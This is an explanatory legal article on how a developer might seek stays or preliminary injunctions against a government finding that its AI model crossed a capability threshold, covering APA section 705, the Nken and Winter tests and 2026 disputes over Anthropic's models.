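# Stays and preliminary injunctions against government findings about AI capabilities

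## What a capability determination is and why a developer would ask for a pause

A capability determination is an official finding, with legal consequences, that a particular AI model or the company that built it has crossed a defined capability threshold. The threshold might concern skill at breaking into computer networks, help with biological weapons, or the ability to carry out AI research. The consequences might include a ban on releasing the model or a duty to guard it more closely. A developer that disputes the finding can ask a court to review it. Because review takes months, the developer will usually ask at the same time for an order that protects it until the court decides. Lawyers call such temporary protection interim relief.

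No reported U.S. case has yet involved a request of this exact kind. Guidance comes from the general rules that federal courts apply to all agencies and from related disputes, the closest of which is the 2026 litigation between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of War.

### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies increasingly use older models to help build new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this change inside one firm. Until 2023, its staff wrote code by hand. They then pasted in short snippets from chatbots, and they now delegate hours of work to agents, AI programs that write and run code on their own. Agents might later build and train the next model themselves.

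The main worry is that if each model shortens the wait for its successor, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. In June 2026, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated research. Automated research was on the list because it could accelerate the other three.

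A capability threshold turns a worry like this into a test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two branches of one such threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. The first is met if a single model could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second concerns the trend across models. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that capabilities advance as far in one year as they would have in two at the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

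On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared this threshold met in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share offering. According to the passage Zinner quotes, the company relied on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In a technical report dated the day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the report's assessment is about a single model, while the declaration is about where the company's research is heading.

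This was a company's finding about itself, not a government finding, and its consequences are mainly steps Anthropic had planned for that situation, such as recording critical development work and publishing risk reports that outsiders review. It is still useful evidence of how hard such a finding is to make. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had studied the same question with access to confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, while the policy requires 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not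 crossed the threshold.

More data would not necessarily have ended the disagreement. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. An agency that made the same finding would probably rely on similar evidence, and the developer opposing it would know the data better. If the agency relied on the "expect" branch, the dispute would be over a forecast, which no test of an existing model can settle.

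Three kinds of legal consequence could follow from a government finding. A release hold would forbid the developer to offer the model to the public or to new customers. Security duties would require stronger protection against theft, especially of the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of them. Reporting duties would require the developer to tell the government what the model can do and how the company uses it. A release hold is an imperfect fit for AI that automates research, because a developer can use a model to build its successor without releasing it. Security and reporting duties can apply to that internal use.

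### What federal law provided in December 2026

No US federal statute creates a capability determination, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. In the meantime, the government has relied on voluntary arrangements and on powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

The main voluntary arrangement began with an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, which contains something close to a capability threshold. According to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the order gave agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director then decides at what level a model counts as a "covered frontier model." Companies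 may give the government 30 days to review a model before release, but Mitchell (2026) notes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the order imposes no mandatory licensing, clearance or permits.

In September, the White House reached a separate accord with six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In early December they agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* as December 31 for hiring an external auditor and January 31, 2027 for putting minimum internal standards in place. These pledges are also voluntary, but the companies may be under more pressure than that word suggests. Hashim and colleagues describe approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach.

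One federal order in 2026 did bind a developer. On June 9 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, informed the company by letter that any foreign person would need a license to access them (S&P Global, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Because the restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, the company said that it would have to disable both models for every customer (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*). By June 27 the government had partly lifted the restriction and was controlling which companies could have access (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration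 partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after the letter.

Lawyers doubted that the powers Commerce had cited extended that far. An essay from the Harvard Law Review points out that one of the regulations applies to military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia and China, while the letter applied to foreign nationals of every country. Commerce also cited a statute that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. An analysis in Lawfare raises the more basic question of whether using a model over the internet is an "export" at all. The House of Representatives had considered this uncertain enough that it passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access.

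The letter is the nearest federal precedent for a capability determination, since it named particular models and changed what their developer could lawfully do. But nothing in these accounts suggests that Commerce measured the models against a threshold set in advance, as a capability determination would. A statute that defined the threshold and named the agency in charge would remove much of the argument about borrowed powers, though developers could still dispute whether a given model had crossed the threshold.

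### Developer D and model M

In a hypothetical case, an agency finds that model M, built by Developer D, has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and it forbids the model's wider release. Judicial review will take four months. D says that the finding is unlawful and that the delay will cost it $2 billion it can never recover.

### The legal terms

The agency's finding about M, together with the ban, is an *agency action* under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The term covers rules, orders, licenses, sanctions and failures to act. Courts generally review an agency action under the APA only once it is final. The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final when the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. The ban on M meets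 both conditions. A government test report that gave M a high score but required nothing probably would not. A developer challenging a designation under the voluntary June framework could face the same problem.

Agencies act mostly through rules and orders. A *rule* usually sets a standard for everyone in a class, as when an agency publishes the capability threshold that all developers must observe. An *order* decides a particular matter, such as whether M has crossed that threshold. (The APA's definition of a rule also includes some statements about a single party, so the number of firms affected does not always determine whether an action is a rule or an order.) The distinction affects who gets a hearing. Agencies normally make binding rules after publishing a draft and inviting public comment. The Constitution may require more when a decision depends on the facts of one party's case. The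 Supreme Court held in *Londoner v. Denver* (1908) that property owners facing a tax assessed on their individual circumstances had a right to be heard in person, but in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) it found no such right when a tax change applied to a whole city. D could challenge the rule by arguing that the agency set the threshold badly, or the order by arguing that M falls below it.

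In *judicial review*, a court examines whether the agency acted lawfully. Judges ask whether Congress gave the agency the power it used, whether the agency followed the required procedure, and whether it gave a reasoned explanation that fits the evidence it had. They do not normally run their own tests on M. D could therefore win if the agency skipped a required step, even if M is dangerous. D could also lose even if another panel of experts would have scored M differently.

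Two kinds of order can allow D to release M right away, while review is still under way. A *stay* suspends the legal force of the agency's decision. An *injunction* tells a party to do something or to stop doing it, and is called a *preliminary injunction* when a court issues it before final judgment. The Supreme Court explained in *Nken v. Holder* (2009) that an injunction directs somebody's conduct, while a stay temporarily removes the authority for that conduct. A stay would therefore suspend the finding about M, along with the ban that rests on it. An injunction would leave the finding in effect but prevent the agency's officials from enforcing the ban against D.

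At the end of the case, a court that concludes the finding was unlawful can order *vacatur*, which permanently removes the finding's legal force, though the agency can make a new finding. Courts sometimes instead send a flawed decision back to the agency for correction while leaving it in force, which lawyers call *remand without vacatur*. D would then have won its challenge but would still be unable to release M.

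### Why the months before judgment matter

Four months would be fast, since challenges to federal agency decisions often take around a year in the court of appeals, and longer where a trial court hears the case first. AI companies replace their models more quickly than that. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it with Mythos 5.2 by early November. If D kept a similar schedule, it would win its case just as M was ceasing to be its best product, and perhaps after customers had signed with a competitor. The government does not ordinarily pay damages for sales a company lost while obeying an unlawful order. Being refused interim relief could therefore harm D nearly as much as losing the case.

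The interim decision also matters to the agency because a release may be impossible to undo fully. Suppose the court grants a stay, D releases M, and the judges uphold the finding four months later. If D sold access only through its own servers, it could shut M off, much as Anthropic planned to do with its two models in June. If D had published the weights, copies would be running on machines that neither D nor the agency controls, and the court could not recall them. Even if D shut M off, the results of four months' use would remain. If M automates AI research, those results could include a more capable system that a customer had used M to train.

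## Where the request is made and what the order suspends

For some agencies, Congress requires challenges to go straight to a court of appeals, so Developer D must make its request there. Otherwise, D sues in a federal district court, which is a trial court. The agency can also suspend its own finding, and D will often have to ask it to do so before asking a court.

Section 705 of the APA, *Relief pending review* (1966), covers both the agency and the reviewing court. The agency may "postpone the effective date of action taken by it, pending judicial review," if it "finds that justice so requires." The court may issue "all necessary and appropriate process" either "to postpone the effective date of an agency action" or "to preserve status or rights" until the review ends, but only "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury" and on whatever conditions are needed. The agency has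 the looser test, since the provision for agencies does not mention irreparable injury.

### Asking the agency

An agency that has just found M dangerous is unlikely to suspend the finding. It might still agree to something smaller, such as letting existing customers keep their access. Section 705 sets no deadline or procedure for an answer, so the agency can decide using the file it already has.

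D should ask the agency only for a pause. In the dispute behind the Supreme Court's *National Republican Congressional Committee v. Brown* (2026), four candidates for Congress asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to set aside a staff notice about the price of political advertising. Two months later, having received no answer, they petitioned a court of appeals, which ruled for them on August 25. The Supreme Court suspended that ruling ten days later because the candidates probably had no right to go to court while their request to the Commission was pending. The Supreme Court's decision rested on the wording of the Communications Act, but an AI statute could contain a similar rule. If D asked the agency to reconsider the finding, it might have to wait for an answer before suing. A request for a stay alone should not cause this problem, since it does not ask the agency to change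 its finding about M.

### A motion in a district court

In a district court, a single judge decides the request. D can move for a postponement under section 705, a preliminary injunction under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, or both. D may have to prove the same things either way. In *Doe v. Noem* (Kennelly, 2026), a federal judge in Illinois applied circuit precedent that the standard is the same for both.

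The judge assesses whether the finding is lawful mainly from the administrative record, the material the agency had when it decided. Each side files sworn statements about harm, and D's might come from its finance staff and its customers. Some of the record on M would probably be secret, so the judge might have to read it under seal.

District courts can act quickly when a deadline is near. Kennelly's case concerned temporary protected status (TPS), which allows people from countries in crisis to live and work in the United States. Six people from Burma sued in December 2025 to keep their status, which was due to end on January 26, 2026. On January 23, the court postponed the termination.

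### A petition in a court of appeals

If Congress has provided for direct review, D petitions a court of appeals, and Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 18 governs its request for a stay. The rule, which the Fourth Circuit publishes as *Stay Pending Review* (2025), ordinarily requires D to ask the agency first. D's motion to the court must either show that asking the agency would be impracticable or report that the agency refused or granted less than D requested, along with any reasons it gave. The motion must also include D's arguments, sworn statements on any disputed facts, and the relevant parts of the record. A panel of judges normally decides, but a single judge can act in an exceptional case when time is too short to convene a panel.

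The record matters more here because an appeals court does not hold a trial. Under the appellate rule *The Record on Review or Enforcement*, the record consists of the agency's order, any findings or report on which the order is based, and the evidence and other papers from the agency's proceedings. D would therefore want to submit its own tests of M while the agency was still deciding, because results produced after the finding might come too late to show that the agency had acted unlawfully.

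The Hobbs Act sends petitions against certain orders of the FCC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and several other agencies to the courts of appeals. *Jurisdiction of the proceeding* (28 U.S.C. 2349, 1966) sets its rules on stays. Filing a petition does not suspend the agency's order, but the court may suspend all or part of it until the final decision. The agency and the Attorney General must have at least five days' notice of the hearing on a request for suspension. If the petitioner would suffer irreparable damage before that hearing, the court may order a temporary stay of up to 60 days, after reasonable notice to the government. The court must make a specific finding that describes the damage and identifies the evidence for it. On a similar finding, it can extend the temporary stay until it rules on the request for a longer one.

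No federal statute provides for government findings about AI capabilities, so none specifies which court would review them. If an agency made such a finding under a statute written for another purpose, a challenge would follow that statute's review provisions, which can be hard to interpret. Anthropic and the Department of War disputed the scope of one such provision, 41 U.S.C. 1327(b), while litigating in two courts.

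### What a stay changes

Jean Marc Nken asked a court of appeals to suspend his deportation while it reviewed his case. A 1996 statute said that no court could "enjoin" a deportation unless the person showed by clear and convincing evidence that the law prohibited it. The Supreme Court held in *Nken* that this test did not apply because Nken was asking for a stay, not an injunction. The Court accepted that either can keep officials from acting, but said that only a stay suspends "the source of authority to act."

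*Nken* was about an appeals court reviewing a deportation order. In an essay published by the George Washington Law Review, Chang makes the same distinction between stays and injunctions for stays under section 705. Whether the order is called a stay or an injunction could matter to D as it did to Nken. If Congress restricted injunctions against a capability determination and did not mention stays, D could argue that the restriction did not apply to stays.

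The two orders could also have different practical effects. Suppose the finding about M triggered a release ban, security duties and reporting duties. A stay of the whole finding would suspend all three, though a court could limit the stay to the ban. After an injunction, the finding would still exist in law, and a state regulator or federal purchasing office whose own rules referred to the finding might keep relying on it.

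Neither order would show that M is safe. A stay would not change the agency's test results, and D would be free to release M while its abilities were still in dispute.

A stay is useful only if the law allowed M's release until the agency made its finding. Frankfurter (1942) explained why for the Supreme Court in *Scripps-Howard Radio, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. Suspending an agency's refusal of a license does not grant the license, so a stay would "stay nothing." Similarly, if Congress made it illegal to release a powerful AI model without approval, D could win a stay of the agency's refusal and still have no right to release M, so its best hope would be a faster final decision.

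### Whether a court can postpone a finding already in effect

A release ban would probably take effect the day the agency announced it, since advance notice would give D time to release M first. The word "postpone" is then hard to apply, because it normally means moving a date that has not yet arrived.

District courts have held agencies to that meaning. In 2017 the Interior Department used section 705 to suspend a rule on valuing royalties from oil, gas and coal, weeks after the rule had taken effect. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2017) ruled the suspension unlawful. The department's Bureau of Land Management then argued that another rule's later compliance date was also an "effective date," but the same court rejected that argument. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Is there a better route to nationwide relief than multiple preliminary injunction* (2023), a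 note by lawyers, lists both decisions and a third from New York.

Courts have read their own power more broadly. According to a summary on the legal research site Midpage, one issue in *Texas v. Biden* (2022) was whether section 705 reaches an action already in effect. The district court suspended the termination of a border program, although the government had ended the program the year before. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit used section 705 in *Louisiana v. FDA* to stay a 2023 regulation on remote prescribing of the abortion drug mifepristone. The Supreme Court has also stayed a rule several weeks after its effective date, though without naming the source of its power. Just Security's *The APA Authorizes “Universal” Stays of Agency Action* points to that order, the February 2016 stay of the Clean Power Plan, a rule on power-station emissions.

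There is a reason to treat agencies and courts differently. An agency that suspends a rule already in force can come close to repealing it without the public comment that a repeal requires, while a court only pauses the rule to check whether it was lawful. The Supreme Court has not settled the question, so D would be wise to ask for an injunction as well. Neither Rule 65 nor the power in section 705 to "preserve status or rights" depends on an effective date. But *Trump v. CASA* limits injunctions, so this relief might protect only the companies that sued.

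### When Congress can remove the power to pause

The *Scripps-Howard* case began in 1939, when the FCC allowed a radio station in Columbus, Ohio, to increase its power and move to the frequency of a station in Cincinnati. The Cincinnati station's owner appealed and asked for a stay. The statute provided for the appeal but did not mention stays, so the Commission argued that the court had no power to grant one. The Supreme Court disagreed. Frankfurter described the power to stay as part of a court's traditional equipment, because an appeal would be pointless if the damage became permanent before the court could correct the error. Congress could take the power away, but it would have to do so clearly.

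Justice Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Murphy. Another part of the same statute provided for stays, and Douglas thought Congress had deliberately treated the two parts differently. The majority's presumption has lasted, and the Court relied on it again in *Nken*. If an AI statute provided for review but did not mention stays, courts would very probably still grant them.

In 1942 the majority knew of only one statute in which Congress had removed the courts' power to grant stays, the wartime Emergency Price Control Act. The Supreme Court upheld that bar in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), a criminal case about beef sold above the legal price. The act let a special court decide whether a price regulation was valid, but no court could suspend the regulation in the meantime. The Court held that this did not deny due process in the circumstances, because the act offered a quick way to test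 a regulation without necessarily risking its penalties. A person who had not applied to the agency for relief, and had not shown that such relief would be inadequate, could not complain that no court could suspend the regulation.

Congress could cite *Yakus* to support a statute that keeps a capability determination in force throughout review. The precedent would be strongest if the statute also gave D a fast hearing. It would be weaker if D had to wait a year, because the Court relied on both the quick alternative and the wartime setting. A rule against wartime inflation also has to bind many sellers at once, whereas the finding about M concerns one company.

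A time limit that Congress sets for an agency can restrict judges too, even if Congress does not mention them. In *Arrow Transportation Co. v. Southern Railway Co.* (1963), a federal commission had suspended a change in railroad rates for the longest period that Congress allowed. The Supreme Court held that courts could not extend the suspension, since Congress had argued over its length for nearly two decades. If an AI statute let an agency hold a model for 90 days, a court could be barred for similar reasons from extending the hold at the request of people who feared the model.

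Congress can also prevent a pause by barring judicial review altogether. The TPS statute bars judicial review of "any determination" about giving a country protected status or ending it. In *Mullin v. Doe* (June 2026), the Supreme Court held that these words cover the steps leading to a decision as well as the decision itself. People from Syria and Haiti therefore could not obtain a postponement by arguing that the government had failed to consult properly. Three justices dissented. If Congress copied the phrase into a law on capability determinations, D would lose its arguments about procedure, evidence and statutory authority, and almost any chance of a stay. Constitutional claims might survive, because Congress must be especially clear to exclude them. The Court did not decide whether the TPS statute was clear enough, because it thought the one constitutional claim before it was unlikely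 to succeed.

### From the first order to the Supreme Court

If D cannot wait a few weeks for a ruling on its motion, it can ask a district judge for a temporary restraining order. Under Rule 65, an order granted without notice to the government lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same length of time. In *Kingdom v. Trump* (2026), the D.C. Circuit quoted its own precedent that the standard for a temporary restraining order is identical to the one for a preliminary injunction.

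To act more quickly, several district courts in 2025 halted executive actions with what they called administrative stays, without first considering whether the challengers were likely to win. Moore (2025), in *So-Called “Administrative Stays” in Trump 2.0*, argues that these orders were really injunctions and almost certainly unlawful. The D.C. Circuit relied on his article in *Kingdom*. The trial judge had extended an order on prisoners' medical care mainly to give himself time to rule on a pending motion, and the appeals court suspended the extension because it saw no clear legal basis for an "administrative injunction." Judge Pillard objected in dissent that the government had never made that argument. Moore does leave open that a true administrative stay might be available when an agency decides a single case, much as a court would. That would suit D, because the finding about M would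 be an order of that type.

If D wins a stay or an injunction, the government will probably try to have it suspended. It must ordinarily ask the district judge first, under the appellate rule on *Stay Or Injunction Pending Appeal*, and can then go to the court of appeals and finally to the Supreme Court. To get a stay pending appeal, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. California* (2026), the government must show that it is likely to succeed and likely to suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of equities does not count against it. If D went straight to a court of appeals, the Supreme Court is the only higher court.

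Administrative stays are well established at these upper levels, where a court uses them to suspend a lower court's order for a few days while it considers a longer stay. Few rules govern them. Justice Barrett wrote in 2024, about the courts of appeals, that there is no single test and that such stays reflect a first impression of the consequences of granting or denying them. Vladeck (2026), in *245. Irreparable Harm, “Administrative” Stays, and the White House Ballroom*, complains that apart from that, the justices have never published any criteria. His example is a one-sentence order of August 2026 in which Chief Justice Roberts, acting alone, let construction of a White House ballroom continue. In D's case, this step could matter more than the later ones. If D planned to publish M's weights, the agency would need an administrative stay within hours, because winning later could not undo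 the release.

A dispute can move from a district court to the Supreme Court within weeks. In late August 2026 the Postal Service issued a rule on election mail. Within days a district judge blocked it with a restraining order, and later turned that order into a nationwide preliminary injunction. On September 14 the Supreme Court refused to suspend the injunction in *United States Postal Service v. California* (2026).

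The process can also take a long time. *Application to Stay the Judgment Issued by the United States District Court* (Sauer, 2026), a filing by the government's chief Supreme Court lawyer, lists every stage of a dispute over protected status for Venezuelans. A district judge postponed the government's decision under section 705 on March 31, 2025. The judge and then the Ninth Circuit refused to suspend the postponement, but the Supreme Court suspended it on May 19, 49 days after it was issued. In September the judge ruled against the government in a final judgment. The earlier stay did not cover that judgment, so the government went back through the same courts and won a second stay on October 3. The case was still going on in November 2026, when Sauer asked for a third. Even the first 49 days would have given D ample time to release M.

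The Supreme Court gave no reasons for the first stay. When it granted the second, in *Noem v. National TPS Alliance* (2025), it said little more than that the legal arguments and relative harms were generally unchanged. Lower courts then had to decide how much such orders bound them in disputes about other countries. The Court had told them in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025) that its interim orders do not settle the merits but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases."

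Kennelly considered the point in March 2026, when he refused the government's request to suspend his ruling on Burma. He could not tell why the justices had sided with the government on Venezuela, and he doubted that the cases were alike, since fewer than 4,000 people from Burma had the status, compared with about 300,000 Venezuelans. The federal appeals courts in New York and Washington had reasoned in much the same way about Syria and Haiti. Three months later, *Mullin v. Doe* reversed the postponements for those two countries, for the reason the government had argued first in the Venezuelan case.

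A judge hearing D's motion could face the same problem if the Supreme Court had already suspended, without explanation, an order protecting another developer. D could point to differences in the models, the evidence and the harm. *Boyle* would allow the judge to take those differences seriously, but the Venezuelan orders proved a good guide to how the justices would eventually rule.

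## The four-part test and the developer's chance of winning

Any court D asks will consider four things: whether D is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm before judgment, how a pause would affect others, and where the public interest lies. Lawyers often call these the Nken factors, after the deportation case. The wording differs slightly between stays and injunctions, and courts disagree about whether severe harm can make up for a weaker legal argument.

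### From the D.C. Circuit to the Supreme Court

An influential early version of the test comes from the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Virginia Petroleum Jobbers Association v. Federal Power Commission* (1958). An association of fuel traders wanted to take part in a Commission hearing on a gas company's plan to supply three cities in Virginia. The Commission refused, and the traders asked the court to halt the proceedings while it reviewed that refusal. The judges thought the traders would probably win, but denied the stay because the harm was not irreparable. If the traders won, the court could order the Commission to consider the gas company's application again.

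The judges called the public interest "crucial" when a statute regulates an industry for the public's benefit, and that view would help an agency that had restricted M. They also said that an injury too slight to justify a stay in one case might be enough in another if the applicant had a stronger chance of winning. This was an early form of what lawyers now call the sliding scale.

The Supreme Court set out its own lists half a century later, in two decisions about five months apart. *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a dispute over naval sonar and marine mammals, concerned a preliminary injunction. According to the law review article *A Mild Winter* (2013), this was the first time the Court had endorsed a four-factor test for such injunctions. In *Nken*, the Supreme Court restated the traditional test for stays. The two versions read as follows:

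| | Stay: the court considers | Preliminary injunction: the plaintiff must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | "a strong showing that he is likely to succeed on the merits" | "that he is likely to succeed on the merits" |
| Harm to the applicant | whether the applicant "will be irreparably injured absent a stay" | "that he is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the absence of preliminary relief" |
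| Harm to others | whether a stay "will substantially injure the other parties interested in the proceeding" | "that the balance of equities tips in his favor" |
| Public interest | "where the public interest lies" | "that an injunction is in the public interest" |

"The merits" are the legal questions the court will decide at the end of the case. In *Nken*, the Court called likely success and irreparable harm "the most critical" factors and said judges should consider the other two once the applicant has shown both. When the government is the opponent, those other two factors, harm to others and the public interest, merge into one question. In both decisions, the Court said that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. A chance of winning that is only "better than negligible" is also too small, but the Court did not say what percentage would count as "likely."

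D would not get an easier test by relying on section 705 of the APA, as Kennelly's ruling on Burma indicated. In *Venezuelan Association of Massachusetts v. United States Citizenship and Immigration Services*, Gorton (2026) called the standard for a section 705 stay "identical" to that for a preliminary injunction and applied the four *Winter* requirements. The text of section 705 mentions only irreparable injury, so the other three requirements come from the courts' traditional practice.

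### Whether severe harm can make up for a weaker case

Suppose the judge thinks the developer has a one-in-three chance of winning the case but would suffer enormous harm without a pause. If the developer must separately show that it is likely to win, the judge will deny the motion. Under a sliding scale, the harm might be enough for the judge to grant the motion despite the weaker case.

*Winter* did not clearly settle which approach is right. The lower courts had accepted a mere possibility of harm because the plaintiffs had a strong legal case, and the Supreme Court rejected that. The law firm Akin Gump concluded in *United States Supreme Court Tightens Standard for Preliminary and Permanent Injunctions* that the Ninth Circuit's sliding scale was gone. Justice Ginsburg defended the sliding scale in her dissent, according to Justia's summary. But the majority did not say what should happen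 in the reverse situation, when the harm is likely and severe but the legal case is merely respectable.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, used that opening in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), a challenge to logging in a burned forest in Montana. It held that a plaintiff who raises "serious questions" about the merits can get an injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor. The plaintiff must still show that irreparable harm is likely and that the injunction is in the public interest. The same court kept a sliding scale for stays after *Nken*. According to LexPlug's summary of the decision, *William Alexander Leiva-Perez v. Eric H. Holder Jr., Attorney General*, the applicant must show that irreparable harm is probable, but severe hardship can make up for a less certain, though still substantial, case.

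The D.C. Circuit has been more doubtful about the sliding scale. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote in a 2009 concurrence that *Winter* had left the old sliding scale without support. Two years later, in *Sherley v. Sebelius*, a case about funding for stem cell research, the court read *Winter* as at least suggesting that likely success is a separate requirement. It did not have to decide the point, because the plaintiffs failed even on the sliding scale. Justice Kennedy had expressed a similar view about stays in his *Nken* concurrence, writing that a strong showing of either likely success or irreparable harm does not excuse a failure to show the other. Only Justice Scalia joined the concurrence, so it did not bind lower courts.

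The Supreme Court came closer to the issue in *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024). The National Labor Relations Board had asked a judge to order Starbucks to rehire workers it had fired during a union campaign in Memphis. The statute let courts grant whatever temporary relief they considered "just and proper," and the lower courts had required little more of the Board than a substantial, nonfrivolous legal theory. The Supreme Court rejected that standard and held that the Board must meet the same four requirements as anyone else unless Congress clearly provides otherwise.

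*Starbucks* makes it harder to defend a test that accepts less than likely success, but the Court did not rule on the Ninth Circuit's "serious questions" approach. The decision would also matter if an AI statute required the agency to ask a court for a temporary hold on M instead of imposing one itself. The agency would then have to show that it was likely to win, and the judge could not simply defer to its preliminary view of the facts.

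A developer with its headquarters in San Francisco might therefore prefer to sue there rather than in Washington, if the statute allows a choice. The advantage is limited, because the sliding scale helps D only if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favor, and the agency will say that releasing M risks a catastrophe. The sliding scale would help more if D were challenging a lesser consequence of the finding, such as a requirement to publish details of M's training that D considered trade secrets. Pausing that requirement might do the government little harm, while publication would be impossible to reverse.

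### The Supreme Court's wording in 2026

In June 2026, the Supreme Court restated the test for stays in *Trump v. Cook*. President Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over alleged mortgage fraud. A district judge's injunction kept her in office, and the government asked the justices to suspend it. The Court said an applicant must show that it "is likely to succeed on the merits of its appeal" and "will likely suffer irreparable harm in the interim," and that the balance of equities tips in its favor. The applicant must also show that the justices "would likely grant certiorari," meaning they would agree to review a ruling against it. That requirement comes from the Court's own practice, since the justices choose most of their cases.

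Eight weeks later, in an unsigned opinion in *Trump v. California* (No. 26A124), the Supreme Court slightly reworded the test, saying that the balance of equities must "not counsel against relief." Read literally, this would let an applicant win when the equities are even, whereas under *Cook* it would lose. But the Court cited *Cook* for the new phrase, so it probably did not mean to change the rule. It addressed certiorari in a footnote, noting that the states opposing the stay did not dispute that the application raised a significant legal question.

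Both majorities also wrote "likely to succeed" without requiring a "strong showing." Justice Gorsuch used the stronger phrase in a 2024 concurrence, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes as the standard formulation, and Justice Jackson used it in her dissent in *Trump v. California*. Both majorities cited *Nken* and neither announced a lower standard, so the difference is probably stylistic.

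Neither decision changes the relative weight of the factors. In *Trump v. California*, the Court repeated that likely success and irreparable harm are the most critical. The order in which the Court considers the factors matters more when it refuses a stay than when it grants one, because an applicant must satisfy every part of the test to get a stay. In *Cook*, the justices said they would "start and stop with the first factor," and they never weighed the government's harm because the government was unlikely to win. Jackson would begin with harm instead, since a party unharmed by an order has no reason to ask for emergency help.

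A second passage in *Trump v. California* is more worrying for D. The Court said that an applicant can show irreparable harm from a "threshold error," such as a ruling by a court without jurisdiction, even if the applicant might lose on the merits. The government won a stay by arguing that the states had sued too early over a presidential order on elections that did not yet harm them, without defending the order's lawfulness. If D won a stay of the finding about M, the government might get that stay suspended without defending the finding, by arguing that D had chosen the wrong court or sued before the finding was final.

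### Arguments that a judge can assess quickly

At the start of the case, D's best arguments are those a judge can check without deciding what M can do. For example, a judge can often tell from the statute and the agency's published documents whether the agency skipped a required step.

In August 2026, for example, Gorton ruled on a challenge by groups representing immigrants to several new policies, including a one-year limit on certain work permits and penalties for asylum applicants who did not pay an annual fee. He rejected the claim that the limit needed public comment, because the agency had only repeated what Congress had written. He also rejected arguments that the limit was retroactive and conflicted with another statute. But he stayed the penalties, because the agency had chosen them itself without asking for comment. Similarly, an agency that copied a capability threshold from a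 statute would probably not need public comment, while one that picked its own threshold usually would. That agency could try to rely on the "good cause" exception, which applies when public comment would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. A real emergency would help its case, but skipping comment would be harder to justify if the agency had been planning the threshold for a year.

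Public comment concerns the rule that sets the threshold. Against the finding about M itself, D would argue that it never had a fair chance to respond. *Cook* gives this argument some support. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the President had probably broken the law by firing Cook without giving her an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. It did not decide whether she had committed fraud. The ruling rested on an old understanding of what it means to hold office for a fixed term, so it would not directly protect a company. But the Court took its description of the minimum hearing from *Londoner*, the property tax case, so D could argue that it should at least have seen M's test results and been able to answer them before the agency decided.

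D could also argue that the agency went beyond its statute. In *Cook*, the Court repeated its 2024 holding that judges must "independently interpret the statute," even when Congress has given the executive discretion. Suppose the statute covers models that can "automate AI research," and the agency counts M even though people must still choose its experiments. The meaning of "automate" is a question of law, which a judge can answer without running a test. The judge might not need to define the word fully. The justices in *Cook* rejected both sides' accounts of what counts as "cause" for removal and left the exact meaning open.

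A judge can spot a missing explanation nearly as easily. If the agency gives M's score and the threshold in its order but does not explain how it tested M, the judge cannot tell whether the decision was reasonable.

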